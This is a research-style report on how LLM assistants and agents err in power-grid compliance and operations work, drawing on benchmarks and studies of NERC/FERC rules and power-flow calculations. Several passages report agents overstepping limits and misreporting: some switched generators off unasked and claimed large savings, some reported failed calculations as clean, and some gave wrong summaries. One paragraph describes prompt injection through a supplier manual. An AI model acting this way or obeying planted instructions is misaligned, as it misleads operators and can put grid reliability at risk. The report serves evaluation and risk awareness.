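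The older Claude model's lead on the IEC 62443 set is too small to show that it knows the standard better. The set has 53 questions, the two Claude models differ by four answers, and the margin of error on either score is roughly 12 points. But the results do suggest that progress on formal standards has been slow. GPT-5 answered only two more of these questions correctly than GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, although it beat that model by 18 points on the Cisco questions.

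Keppler and colleagues think the training data contain plenty of general security material but relatively little text from formal standards. That explanation may apply less to NERC, which publishes its standards for free, than to the IEC, which sells most of its own. The questions came from websites where people share exam material, which tend to favour difficult or surprising questions, so a random selection might have produced higher scores.

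### What the scores leave out

Operators and compliance analysts rarely have four answers to choose from. On a four-option test, a blind guess is right a quarter of the time. If an LLM can answer a share *k* of the questions correctly without guessing and guesses blindly on the rest, its expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. On that assumption, Gemma's 52% corresponds to answering about 36% of the questions without guessing, and the 80% pass mark to about 73%. If the LLM can rule out an absurd option, its guesses are right more often.

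Open questions remove this help but need a grader, whose mistakes affect the score. According to EPRI Journal, EPRI grades automatically with Inspect, a testing framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, and can call on experts for high-stakes or borderline answers. Automatic grading makes it practical to score thousands of answers. It is less suited to an answer that is correct but omits one exception, and in a legal text the correct answer may depend on that exception.

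An average also doesn't reflect how serious each error is. Suppose one answer gets the history of a withdrawn standard wrong and another gives the interval for Real-time Assessments as 60 minutes instead of 30. Both lose one mark, but the second could put a company in violation every hour. EPRI's weighting doesn't solve this, because it is based on difficulty rather than consequence. The interval in R13 is easy to look up, so a question about it would probably count least.

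The more answers a task depends on, the more likely it is that at least one is wrong. If a new procedure depends on ten answers and the errors are independent, an assistant that is right 67% of the time gets all ten right in about 2% of cases. This rises to about 60% at 95% accuracy and 90% at 99%. These figures are rough because real errors tend to cluster around difficult subjects, but work from an assistant with a respectable score on single questions can still need a lot of correction in practice.

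Most of these scores also do little to measure whether an LLM recognises what it doesn't know. The reactor examination gives zero for both a blank and a wrong answer. *PS-HalluBench* (2026), a set of 200 power-system questions, is designed to expose failures that include confident answers to questions lacking essential information. Other researchers have moved on to testing agents. For *PowerBench* (2026), Wang, Yao and colleagues had to generate artificial equipment records because real operating data are confidential.

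The companies that made the four models in EPRI's table have all since released newer ones that reason and calculate better. Scores on expert-level questions and engineering problems have therefore probably risen, perhaps by a lot. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026) cites ElecBench, a 2024 test of LLMs on power dispatch (deciding how much each generator should produce). ElecBench is older than all four models and is now mainly of historical interest.

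Better reasoning will help less where the answer depends on facts the model doesn't have, such as which version of TOP-003 applies in Ontario today or which of NERC's categories a company belongs to. The GridCodex results show how much accuracy can then depend on whether the search finds the right documents.

### No public test of NERC's standards

No public benchmark devoted to NERC's standards appears to exist. EPRI's 35-topic benchmark may include questions on them, but its published summaries give no separate score. The closest test is in *Large Foundation Models for Power Systems* (2023), which compares GPT-4's answers to two technical questions about FERC Order No. 901 with and without retrieval. This 177-page order directs NERC to write standards for solar plants, wind farms, batteries and other sources that connect to the grid through power electronics. The paper concludes that retrieval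 allows a deeper understanding of such documents.

Two answers are too few to measure accuracy, so the experiment is only a demonstration. One of the paper's sample technical questions asks which reliability standard in the order is "the most useful one", which has no correct answer. GPT-4 is also several generations old, so the experiment provides almost no evidence about how today's assistants handle NERC's rules.

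A proper test would have to ask the same question for a balancing authority and a generator operator, for the United States and Ontario, and for dates before and after a new version takes effect, because the requirements can differ in each case. Some questions should cite withdrawn requirements, such as R19 of TOP-001-6, to see whether the assistant notices. Experienced auditors would need to agree on the reference answers, and the results should list serious errors separately from trivial ones.

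EPRI plans to test assistants that use retrieval, including one built on its own research library, and to run pilots with member utilities. Meanwhile, a compliance department can write a small test from questions it has already settled with its auditors, although a small test cannot rule out rare errors. Even if the assistant answered 100 such questions without a mistake, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3%.

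## How does an assistant give a wrong compliance answer that nobody notices?

Confident wrong guidance is an incorrect answer with no sign of doubt that would prompt the reader to check it. It is more dangerous than a mistake the reader can recognize. In compliance work, it can lead to a silent rule violation, a breach that neither the assistant nor the company's ordinary checks report. Benchmark scores show how often LLMs are wrong, but not how easily a reader can catch an error, which depends on the error's cause.

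### Invented and misused citations

The crudest error is citing a rule that doesn't exist. An assistant might cite "Requirement R40 of TOP-001-6", although the standard has no such requirement. An LLM predicts text that looks like a citation, and NERC's numbering is so regular that a false citation looks just like a real one.

Courts have seen this problem more often than any other institution. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), a paper on how LLMs handle missing legal authority, cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving false AI output, 1,264 of them from 2026. In *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), Liu, Stammbach and Henderson found over 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations, and the number grew each year. More lawyers now use these tools, which probably explains part of the growth, but the rate of invented citations also did not fall consistently across eight generations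 of ChatGPT models. GPT-5.1 invented them more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024.

Retrieval reduces false answers but doesn't eliminate them. In an earlier test, commercial legal research tools that used retrieval gave false or unsupported answers to 17% to 33% of questions, compared with at least 58% for general-purpose models. Those figures are now mainly of historical interest. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) reports that a more recent study of 221,000 web addresses cited by LLMs found that 3 to 13% were fabricated, even with retrieval.

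A compliance analyst can expose an invented NERC requirement in about a minute, because the standards are free and numbered. A real citation that doesn't support the claim takes longer to catch, because the analyst has to read the requirement itself. Suppose an assistant cites R13 of TOP-001-6 for the claim that a transmission operator must run its Real-time Assessments in its own control room. R13 does cover Real-time Assessments, but it requires the operator only to "ensure" that they are performed, so the operator can rely on someone else to perform them.

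Software is not yet good at this kind of checking. Liu and colleagues inserted errors into 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs and asked five models to find them. GPT-5, working as an agent, caught 84.4% of the errors, but its F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of warnings that were correct, was only 55.0%. If both figures come from the same counts, about 59% of its warnings were false alarms. It needed an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt. All five models had trouble with the subtle errors.

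In court, an opposing lawyer also has good reason to look up every citation, and a judge can punish a false one. No opposing lawyer checks a utility's memo interpreting a NERC standard, and perhaps nobody outside the company reads it before the next audit. There is no public count of such errors in grid compliance, but we can infer little from that about how common they are.

### A real rule that does not apply

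*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026), a position paper, argues that a legal claim can cite a real source and still be unreliable, because the source must also support the claim in the right jurisdiction, on the right date and with the right legal status. Answers about grid rules can fail this test in many ways.

An assistant can rely on the wrong version of a standard. For example, FERC has approved CIP-003-11, but companies must follow an older version until the new one takes effect. According to FERC's *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026), the new version requires companies to detect malicious communications in all traffic into or out of a low-impact system, not just in suppliers' remote access. An assistant that still uses the old text after the new version takes effect would leave out most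 of that duty.

The dates are also easy to confuse. The order's effective date, 26 May 2026, is when FERC's decision takes effect. CIP-003-11 has a separate effective date, which FERC approved along with the implementation plan. An assistant could copy the order's date correctly and still be wrong about when companies must comply. A document library can also fall behind on many standards at once. FERC approved CIP-003-11 on the same day as 11 other updated security standards, according to T&D World's *FERC Approves Rules to Strengthen Reliability of American Power Grid*.

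Some rules apply only to certain types of company or plant. Most NERC standards cover the bulk electric system (BES), a legal category that broadly includes transmission equipment operating at 100 kilovolts or more and the larger generators connected at that level. Since May 2026, NERC has also had a "Category 2" for owners and operators of smaller inverter-based plants, such as solar farms and batteries. It covers plants outside the BES that have a total rating of at least 20 megavolt-amperes (MVA) and connect at 60 kilovolts or more. These plants become subject to the rules in stages, according to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *NERC Proposes Which Reliability Standards Will Initially Be Applicable to Non-BES IBRs*.

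Suppose the owner of a 30 MVA battery in Category 2 asks which security standards apply. If the assistant lists a BES plant's duties, the owner may spend money unnecessarily. The opposite mistake, giving a BES plant the shorter Category 2 list, leaves duties unmet. People could easily confuse the two as well. In Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings*, a consultancy's commentary on recent audits, Patrick Miller guesses that many readers will assume Category 2 registration makes the CIP standards apply.

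The rules that apply to a plant depend on its technology as well as its size. In 2022, a routine fault in West Texas led to the loss of 2,555 megawatts of solar and conventional generation, partly because solar plants failed to stay connected during the disturbance. NERC then wrote PRC-029-1 for solar, wind and storage. pv magazine's *Inverter-based resource performance history leads to US regulatory change* (2026) describes it as stricter than the earlier PRC-024 requirements. An assistant that checks a solar plant's settings against PRC-024 may therefore approve settings that PRC-029-1 forbids.

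An LLM may also read a defined term in its everyday sense. A solar plant joins the BES when its "gross nameplate rating" exceeds 75 MVA, but people usually describe a plant's size in megawatts. Megawatts measure the power that does useful work, while MVA also includes reactive power, which supports voltage. At a typical power factor of 0.9, a plant rated at 80 MVA delivers 0.9 × 80 = 72 megawatts. An assistant that compares 72 with 75 would wrongly conclude that the plant is outside the BES.

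An assistant can misapply an exception that refers to other parts of a rule. The BES definition excludes some radial systems, which are lines that branch off from a single connection point. If a radial system contains generators, the exclusion applies only when they total no more than 75 MVA and fall outside three "inclusions" elsewhere in the definition. One of these covers blackstart units, the generators that a transmission operator plans to use to restart the grid after a blackout. Suppose a radial line has one 30 MVA hydro unit that the restoration plan names as a blackstart unit. An assistant that reads the exclusion and the size limit but doesn't follow the cross-reference would wrongly exempt the line.

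### What the search misses or brings in

An assistant with retrieval can give a wrong answer because its search missed the relevant passage. In the GridCodex test, plain retrieval usually missed it. Shi and colleagues had added instructions meant to stop the LLM from inventing material when the search failed, but the results were still poor, so telling an assistant not to guess is weak protection.

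The passage may also be missing from the library. FERC did not attach the text of CIP-003-11 to Order No. 918. A company that loads only the order and asks about the standard will get an answer based on FERC's summary, which describes the new controls in general terms. The summary is accurate, and the answer may read well and cite a federal document, but it can't contain the exact wording that an auditor will apply.

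Other passages mislead when the search separates them from their context. In the same order, FERC describes one person's request for mandatory deadlines for responding to attacks, but it declines to make its approval depend on additional response requirements. If the search returns the request without the refusal, an assistant may present the deadlines as law. Meeting notes, drafts and suppliers' brochures can mislead it in the same way.

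An attacker who can add to the document library, or change a web page that the assistant reads, could also insert instructions to the LLM. For example, a supplier's manual might contain a hidden instruction to treat the product as meeting every CIP requirement. The LLM receives the retrieved text together with the user's question, and it has no fully reliable way to separate material it should report from instructions it should follow. The resulting answer and its source would look normal to the user.

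### Why the tone does not reveal the error

A person who is unsure often hesitates or suggests asking someone else. An LLM's answer can also include words of doubt, but they are useful only if they appear more often when the answer is wrong. Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Overconfidence is confidence minus accuracy, so a model with an average confidence of 90% and an accuracy of 70% is overconfident by 20 points.

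Training may make models overconfident. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) describes work by Xie and colleagues, who found that models trained to imitate example answers tend to be fairly well calibrated, but that further training that rewards preferred answers tends to make them overconfident. The firm language of standards and official guidance probably adds to the effect, since an LLM that imitates it will sound firm too.

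Confident wording is too weak a sign of accuracy to rely on. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) compared the wording of LLM answers with their accuracy on general exam questions. Among GPT-4o's strongly worded answers, 15.22% were wrong across all the languages tested, and 11% were wrong in English. For two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, the figures were about 39% and 49%. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate when its wording was strong, while the Llama models showed no significant difference. Newer models have overtaken all three, so the exact rates are a poor guide to a tool that a utility would buy today.

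Asking the assistant to rate its confidence as a number doesn't reliably help either. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* tested six recent leading models on judging an author's age. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether the answer was right or higher when it was wrong. Average confidence also differed a lot between models, so a high number depended more on which model the user had chosen than on whether the answer was right. The task was narrow, though, and very different from reading a standard.

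A broader study, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), found a more favourable result: a strong positive relationship between confidence and accuracy, especially for models that reason before they answer. But confidence changed too little with difficulty. On one easy task, the models' stated confidence was 80.5% and their accuracy was 92.0%. If their confidence is similar on hard questions, they will be overconfident. Compliance questions that depend on exceptions and version dates are probably among the hard ones.

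For legal work, *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) proposes the high-confidence error rate, which fits this danger well. It is the share of all cases in which the model reaches a wrong legal conclusion and rates its confidence at 9 or 10 out of 10. If a model answers 100 questions, gets 12 wrong and gives nine of those a 9 or 10, its rate is 9%. The paper reports a pronounced pattern of such errors and treats the rate as a measure of risk rather than of calibration. If a model rates every answer 10, its high-confidence error rate equals its ordinary error rate, so a buyer should ask for both rates.

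### An invented example: a solar plant in three phases

This hypothetical case uses real thresholds. A company builds a solar plant in three stages of 40 MVA each and connects it to the grid at 138 kilovolts. Its compliance analyst asks an assistant when the company must register the plant with NERC.

| Phase | Starts selling power | Total in operation | Above the 75 MVA threshold for the BES? |
|---|---|---|---|
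| One | June 2026 | 40 MVA | No |
| Two | January 2027 | 80 MVA | Yes |
| Three | March 2028 | 120 MVA | Yes |

The assistant replies that the company must register in March 2028, on the commercial operation date, when all testing will be complete. The document it cites, NERC's registration procedure, is real, and its definition of the commercial operation date does refer to the completion of all initial testing and commissioning. But the search missed the passage on plants that open in stages, so the LLM applied "all" to the whole plant.

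*Registration and Certification* (Quigley, 2024), a presentation from NERC's regional body in Texas, sets out the rule for phased plants. The owner must register when the total rating of the phases in commercial operation rises above the threshold. For this plant, that happens in January 2027, 14 months before the date the assistant gave. The Texas body asks for applications a month before the expected registration date, and the owner must comply with all applicable standards from the day registration takes effect. The owner therefore has to do most of the preparation in 2026.

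If the analyst accepts the answer, the plant runs above the threshold for 14 months without meeting its security duties. Nobody rates its computer systems by impact under CIP-002, so nobody is assigned the duties that depend on that rating. Even if the systems are low-impact, as most are, CIP-003 requires a plan for responding to security incidents.

The answer also omits an earlier date, so a reviewer who corrected only the March 2028 date would still have an incomplete answer. Phase one, at 40 MVA and 138 kilovolts, is already large enough for Category 2. According to WECC, the regional body for the western grid, Category 2 compliance took effect on 15 May 2026. The company should therefore have registered the plant as Category 2 when phase one opened and prepared to bring it into the BES with phase two.

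### What FERC's auditors found

People have also made this mistake without an assistant. On 13 October 2026, FERC staff published lessons from their CIP audits of several companies over the previous fiscal year. In multiple cases, according to Ampyx Cyber, auditors found solar, wind or battery plants that had finished testing and were producing above the BES threshold, although nobody had identified and rated their computer systems. Some owners hadn't registered with NERC, while others had registered but hadn't applied the rating criteria to their new plants.

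FERC staff traced both problems to owners who misunderstood, or did not know, how NERC defines the commercial operation date. Several owners had a separate date for each phase and planned to consider registration only after the whole plant was finished. One ran above the threshold for more than a year before it registered. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Control and NERC CIP* notes that FERC did not attribute these gaps to AI.

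The audits show that experienced owners can misread this definition and that the resulting violation can last more than a year, but they covered too few companies to show how common the mistake is. An assistant that found the passage on phased plants could have corrected the owners. But if an owner's planning documents already contain the instruction "register at full build-out", an assistant that searches them may repeat the mistake and cite the company's own plan as support.

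Auditors also found two arrangements in which a parent company or a contractor controlled plants for several generator operators from one place. Each operator had rated its own systems as low-impact, but the plants together met the criteria for medium impact, which carries more requirements. An assistant with access to only one operator's files would probably make the same mistake, because the correct rating also depends on the other operators' plants.

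### How the error stays hidden and spreads

A late registration does not affect the output of the solar plant in the example, so the plant would sell power normally for all 14 months. SCADA alarms depend on measurements, none of which show that an owner has missed a legal duty.

The usual audit may not find the problem either, because audits cover registered companies and would miss an owner that has never registered. The Regional Entities also check their territories for gaps in responsibility, which may reveal a missing company. If the owner has already registered for another plant, an auditor can ask about the new one, as FERC's auditors did.

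Inside the company, the mistake can spread from one document to the next. The analyst asks the assistant to turn its answer into a registration timetable, add the dates to the compliance calendar, and later check that the company has met them. The company passes this check because the dates contain the original error. Schlottmann's *Integrating AI into Compliance Programs* lists document review, evidence indexing and compliance testing among the tasks that AI tools may assist with. If a company uses one tool for all of these tasks and for interpreting the rules, its documents are consistent with one another, but it has no independent confirmation that they are correct.

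Asking the assistant to review its own answer is also weak protection. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared models' confidence in their own answers with their confidence in a user's answers. In one group of wrong answers, models had almost no confidence in the user's and up to 60% confidence in their own. An analyst might get a more critical review by presenting the answer as a colleague's, though the study did not test compliance questions.

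By the time someone questions the timetable, the original answer may be hard to reconstruct. Ampyx Cyber points out that suppliers can change the LLM behind a product without changing the product's name. The same question might then get the correct answer. Unless the company saved the first reply and its sources, nobody could tell whether the search, the documents or the LLM had caused the error.

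A shared assistant can remove the disagreements that normally expose mistakes. Suppose 20 analysts at different plants each have a 5% chance of misreading a rule. If their errors are independent, on average one of them gets it wrong, and that person's reading conflicts with the other 19. Suppose instead that all 20 use one assistant, which has a 5% chance of misreading the rule and gives everyone the same answer. The average number of wrong readings is still one, but there is a 5% chance that all 20 are wrong. Analysts who compare notes in that case will agree, and may take that as confirmation.

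Real errors fall somewhere between these cases. An LLM's answer can change with the wording of a question, and people also share misunderstandings, as the owners in FERC's audits did. One advantage of a shared assistant is that a company that keeps its logs can find everyone who received the wrong answer and correct them all at once, but someone has to discover the error first. If a consultant or software supplier provides the same assistant to many utilities, the wrong reading can spread well beyond the company that discovers it.

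## How can a recommended operating action break a limit without a warning?

Suppose three identical lines supply a district that uses 300 MW, and each line can carry 140 MW in an emergency. They share the load equally, so each carries 100 MW and looks safe. If one fails, the other two carry 150 MW each, which is 7% over the limit. The N-1 rule requires that any two lines be able to carry the whole import, so the district can import only 2 × 140 = 280 MW. A power plant inside the district or lower demand has to cover the other 20 MW.

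Suppose a planner asks an assistant whether the district can import the full 300 MW tomorrow while its own small plant is shut for repairs. The assistant compares 100 MW with 140 MW and says yes. Its figures are correct and its answer contains no warning, but the plan breaks the N-1 rule as soon as it takes effect.

The control room's contingency analysis should catch this mistake on the day, because it calculates the flows after each possible loss. It will give no warning, however, if it contains the same error as the assistant, for example because both use the same outdated line rating. Even if the control room does find the problem, the plant may already have been taken apart and be unable to supply the missing 20 MW.

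An assistant that remembers the N-1 rule can still push the district past a limit in other ways:

| What goes wrong | In the district |
|---|---|
| Old or wrong grid data | Hot weather has lowered the emergency rating to 130 MW, so the safe import is 260 MW, but the assistant still uses 140 MW and approves 280 MW |
| A simplified calculation that ignores voltage | An import of 280 MW passes the check on line flows, but the voltage would fall too low after a line failure |
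| A failed calculation reported as a result | The simulation of the line failure finds no solution, and the assistant reports that it found no overloads |
| Cost put before limits | Imported power is cheaper than local power, so the assistant recommends importing all 300 MW |
| A correct result wrongly summarised | The simulator returns 150 MW for the line failure, but the assistant gives the present 100 MW as the highest flow |

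### When the LLM does the arithmetic

An LLM without a simulator has to generate flows and voltages the same way it generates any other text. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Optimize Under Constraints?* (Bernier, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on optimal power flow, the calculation that finds the cheapest output for each generator while keeping the grid within its limits. Six open-weight models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, received descriptions of test grids with 14, 30 and 118 buses, the points where lines, generators and customers connect. Each experiment used 1,000 questions, and a program checked every answer in a readable format.

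On the two smaller grids, the answers kept nearly all generators within their capacity and at least 96% of buses within their voltage range. But the power entering a bus must also equal the power leaving it, and this was true at only 0.1% to 25% of buses, depending on the model and the grid.

The prompt gives each generator's minimum and maximum, so a model can meet those limits by picking a number in between for each generator. It can't get the power balance at a bus right one number at a time, because that balance depends on the voltages at neighbouring buses, which depend on their own neighbours. A reader who compared each figure with its own limit would find almost nothing wrong with a physically impossible result.

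Training helped little. Fine-tuning on correct solutions improved the format of the answers, but they still passed about 55 to 60% of all checks. Bernier and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which rewarded models for meeting the constraints. One model's power-balance score rose from 10.6% to 24.6% on the 30-bus grid but fell from 3.9% to 1.4% on the 14-bus grid.

These models are small, and a utility would probably buy a stronger one. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (Rojas, Albassam and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 on calculating complete power flows, with and without a simulator. The standard test grids are probably in the models' training data, so the study used 40 variants of each grid with randomly changed loads and generator settings. The ranges below cover the three models without a simulator.

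| Test grid | Average error in line flows | Average error in voltage |
|---|---|---|
| 14 buses | 2.3 to 5.2 MW | 0.2 to 0.7% |
| 30 buses | 6.4 to 10.9 MW | 0.6 to 0.9% |
| 57 buses | 31 to 41 MW | 9 to 10% |
| 118 buses | 54 to 99 MW | 0.7 to 0.8% |

On the largest grid, the voltage estimates were within 1% on average, but the flow estimates were useless. Most voltages on a healthy grid are close to their normal value, so a guess near that value is usually close to correct. In the three-line district, a safe plan and an unsafe one differ by 10 MW per line. Using a newer model did not solve the problem, as GPT-5.5, the newest, had the largest flow errors on both the 57-bus and the 118-bus grid.

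When the LLMs used a simulator, the average flow error fell below 0.003 MW for every model and grid. Rojas and colleagues point out that this is expected because the simulator does the calculation. Their test mainly shows that the LLMs sent the right request and copied the result accurately.

### What the simulator leaves to the LLM

Reporting the state of a grid is easier than fixing a problem on it. Rojas and colleagues also built an agent on GPT-4o, an older model, and gave it 39 scenarios on the three smaller grids. Most contained a problem, such as a lost line, an overload or a power flow with no solution. The agent could change generator settings, switch lines or cut demand, then rerun the power flow and try again, for up to 50 steps.

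The agent removed every violation in 17 of the 39 scenarios. An LLM that proposed a single repair without a simulator did so in three. Overall, the agent reduced the number of violations from 497 to 237, while the LLM alone reduced it to 475. Some of this advantage comes from having many attempts instead of one. The agent's success rate fell as the grids grew, from 8 of 13 scenarios on the 14-bus grid to 3 of 13 on the 57-bus grid, where it used about three times as many tool calls and often ran out of steps.

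The researchers counted violations with the simulator instead of trusting the agent's report, so the unrepaired cases were visible. A less visible problem is that a grid counted as repaired if it had no violations in its state after the repair. The test did not go on to remove another line, so the district importing 300 MW would pass.

### Which failures does the agent test?

Control rooms already have software that checks the N-1 rule by simulating each possible failure in turn. The agents in several recent studies instead had to decide which failures to simulate, and they missed dangerous ones.

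In *Integrating Agentic Artificial Intelligence with High-Performance Computing for Grid Planning*, Konjicija and Peleš (2026) connected four LLMs to ExaGO, a set of power flow programs from Oak Ridge National Laboratory. They used an artificial grid representing part of Illinois, with 200 buses and 246 lines and transformers. Each agent had up to 20 rounds to test single-line outages systematically and identify the most critical lines.

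All four agents found the most expensive outage, the loss of a line to a nuclear plant, which would raise generation costs by 21.6%. Two other outages were worse because no combination of generator outputs could keep the grid within its limits after either one. Konjicija and Peleš associate this result with a possible blackout. GPT-5.4, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro found one of the two, the loss of the line from bus 29 to bus 30. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found neither, and no agent found the other, the loss of the line from bus 15 to bus 16.

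Konjicija and Peleš suspect that the agents did not go far enough down the list of heavily loaded lines. Using more rounds did not guarantee finding the missing line, since GPT-5.4 used 18 and still missed it. The final reports listed critical lines, and an engineer who read only that list could easily assume every other line had passed.

A program could have run all 246 power flows in about five seconds, since an ordinary power flow on this grid takes about 0.02 seconds. A single call to an LLM takes 20 to 30 seconds. Optimal power flow is slower, but it still makes little sense to let an LLM choose which lines to test when software can test every one. Konjicija and Peleš also recommend a broader sweep. They conclude that all four agents performed the tasks well, which seems generous given that none found both of the dangerous outages. Each agent attempted each task only once, so the differences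 between models may be partly luck.

Agreement between models is not a reliable substitute for a complete check. In *GridMind*, Jin, Kim and Kwon (2025) asked agents built on six LLMs for the five most critical lines on the 118-bus grid. Five agents gave the same list, with a worst overload of 137%. The GPT-5 Mini agent listed one different line and reported a worst overload of 165%. If all six started from the same conditions, that line must account for the higher figure, and the other five agents missed the most serious outage. Jin and colleagues had no reference answer to check the lists against, though a full sweep of the grid would have given them one.

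Checking every combination takes a lot of computation when two pieces of equipment can fail together. A grid with 10,000 lines and transformers has about 50 million pairs, so engineers have to select which ones to study. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for this task. The AI agent receives the grid data and a set of tools, and a hidden evaluator recalculates the physics and scores the agent's report. An outage earns full credit only if the agent both simulated and reported it, so an agent can't score well with a plausible list it never checked.

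The pilot used eight versions of a 39-bus grid with 1,035 possible pairs. Each agent could simulate 80 pairs and report 20. The table shows what share of the 20 worst pairs each method both simulated and reported.

| Method | Share of the 20 worst pairs |
|---|---|
| Simple rule: simulate the pairs of most heavily loaded lines | 52% |
| GPT-5.5 | 30% |
| Qwen3.5 | 8% |
| Random selection | 8% |
| Command-R 35B | 2% |
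| Mistral-Nemo 12B | 1% |

GPT-5.5 could have reached about 52% by using its tool for ranking pairs by line loading, simulating the first 80, and reporting the worst. Its score varied widely between versions of the grid. Command-R simulated 13% of the worst pairs but submitted a report in only one of the eight versions. Mistral-Nemo stopped after 28 simulations on average. None of the LLM agents tried to make the grid safer, although they had a tool for adjusting generator output. A scripted method that used the tool reduced the average severity of the worst pairs by about 8%.

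The benchmark also defines a "false-safe" rate, the share of dangerous outages missing from the list the agent checked and reported. This measure suits the problem well, but the pilot's settings make it hard to use. The evaluator classes 52 outage pairs as dangerous and an agent can report only 20, so even a perfect agent would have a false-safe rate of 62%. Mylonas and colleagues leave the rate out of their results table.

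A companion benchmark, PowerAgentBench-Dyn, covers dynamic studies, which simulate the seconds after a fault to see whether the generators stay in step and the voltage recovers. Tsybina, Brunhoeber and colleagues (2026), in *AgentiGrid*, report that the failed runs in this line of work came from trouble running the simulator rather than poor engineering reasoning. They also found that earlier agents for dynamic studies did not check results against stability criteria, apart from one ranking of outages by severity. A simulation can finish without an error message even though the simulated grid has become unstable.

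Tsybina and colleagues' own agent did check such criteria. In 120 sessions with four LLMs on an artificial grid of 10,000 buses, it issued the correct commands and reached the correct pass or fail verdict every time. However, the prompts named the bus, the type of fault, its timing and the voltage limits, so this agent, unlike Konjicija and Peleš's agents, did not have to decide what to study. Together, these results suggest that current agents can run a well-specified simulation reliably but are much less dependable at choosing which simulations a safe decision requires.

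### Cost before feasibility

Konjicija and Peleš give another reason why the agents missed dangerous outages. The prompt asked them to rank lines "by cost increase, voltage violation, or infeasibility", and the agents gave priority to cost because it came first. A power engineer would rank an outage that could cause a blackout above one that makes electricity more expensive, whatever the order of the words. The researchers did not repeat the test with the order reversed, so the explanation is plausible but unproven. If it is right, a planner could change the result of a safety study by reordering the criteria in the prompt.

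The agents also received a trick task. They had to reduce the cost of generation by adjusting generator output within the limits, but the grid was already running at the lowest cost, $27,564. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 correctly reported that they could not improve on it. GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro switched generators off without being asked and reported savings of 37% and 35%.

Those savings were possible because the grid had a large spinning reserve, which is spare capacity on running generators that operators keep in case another generator fails. The cheaper plans passed a check of the grid with everything else working, but the study does not show whether they left enough reserve to cover the loss of the largest generator, and a manager who saw only the 37% saving would have no reason to ask.

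Breaking a constraint often makes a plan look cheaper. Rojas and colleagues had LLMs schedule electric-car charging at a site limited to 50 kW, using records from 20 days. The best possible schedules cost $100.83 a day on average. Without an optimiser, Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced schedules that cost only $62.84 but left about 265 kWh undelivered, compared with 28 kWh in the best schedules. GPT-4o's schedules cost $95.29 and peaked at 77 kW on average, far above the limit. When the same models could call the optimiser, they matched its results on all 20 days.

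Even a correct optimiser can leave too little margin, because it lowers costs by using whatever the limits allow, and its answer often lies right on them. In Tsybina and colleagues' study, the cheapest solution left 25 buses close to their voltage limits. It passed the steady-state check, but after simulated faults at four different locations, between 32 and 67 buses settled above the upper limit. The excess was tiny, at most 0.044% of normal voltage, but it shows how a plan that satisfies every limit in one calculation may break one in the next.

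### Calculations that ignore voltage

Engineers often use a simplified calculation called DC power flow, which, despite its name, describes ordinary AC grids. It assumes that the voltage is normal everywhere and ignores reactive power. This makes it fast, and its line flows are usually close enough for a first check, but it also means that the calculation can never reveal a low voltage.

The reactive power that a line consumes grows with the square of its current. When the district imports 280 MW, each of its three lines carries 93.3 MW, and their total consumption is proportional to 3 × 93.3², or about 26,100. After one line fails, the other two carry 140 MW each, and the total is proportional to 2 × 140² = 39,200, about 50% more. If nothing nearby can supply the extra reactive power, the voltage in the district falls, so the true safe import could be well below the 280 MW that a DC power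 flow would still show as safe.

Chehade and Zhu (2026) tested this gap in *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid*. They studied deliberate line shutdowns, which some utilities use in dangerous weather to avoid starting wildfires. Operators may then open at most three more lines. This can help because power divides between parallel paths according to their electrical properties, not their ratings, so opening one path can relieve an overloaded line elsewhere.

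In one study, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini on switching plans from an optimiser that used DC power flow, then tested the model's plans on the 118-bus grid with a full AC power flow. The AC calculation failed to find a solution in half of the scenarios with the original model, and in fewer than 10% after fine-tuning. A failed calculation does not prove that the real grid would collapse, but nobody should carry out a plan whose voltages the software can't determine. The calculation failed even less often for plans from a small conventional neural network trained on the same optimiser plans.

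Chehade and Zhu then trained the model on 440 pairs of plans, with the plan that gave better voltages marked as preferable. Typical voltages improved, but some scenarios still had poor ones. The result may also look better than it is, because the comparison covered only scenarios in which every trained method produced a solvable power flow, which leaves out some of the hardest cases. The voltage score also added up all deviations from normal, however small, so a better score does not show that every bus stayed within its limits.

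The model also received only which lines were off and which it was allowed to open. It had no loads or line ratings, so it could not calculate what its plan would do. Chehade and Zhu treat its output as a set of candidate plans for other software to check.

### Wrong data, failed calculations and mistaken summaries

Power flow software starts with a guess and improves it step by step. It "converges" when the remaining mismatch is small enough. If it doesn't converge, its last numbers are meaningless, although they may look normal. An agent therefore has to check for convergence before it reports any results.

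A message that the calculation converged is not always enough to trust the result. Jin and colleagues published a log in which their agent solves the 118-bus grid and reports that the calculation converged with no voltage or line limits broken. The agent also reports total demand of 4,242 MW and total generation of 3,868 MW, but no grid can run steadily with a 374 MW shortfall.

The agent noticed the gap, flagged it and suggested possible causes, as a careful engineer would. The cause was probably harmless. The log counts 53 generators, but the paper lists 54 for this grid, so the total may have left one out. Still, Jin and colleagues' design requires a very strict check on power balance before the agent interprets a result, and this result got through. If the reply had mentioned only that the calculation converged without violations, the user would have had no warning.

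In the same log, the most heavily loaded line was at 3.97% of its rating. In the separate outage test on this grid, the worst overload was at least 137%. Losing one line is unlikely to raise the loading from 4% to 137%, so the two results probably used different line ratings. If a grid model contains placeholder ratings that are far too high, almost any plan will pass the simulator's checks, even though its calculations are correct for the data it received.

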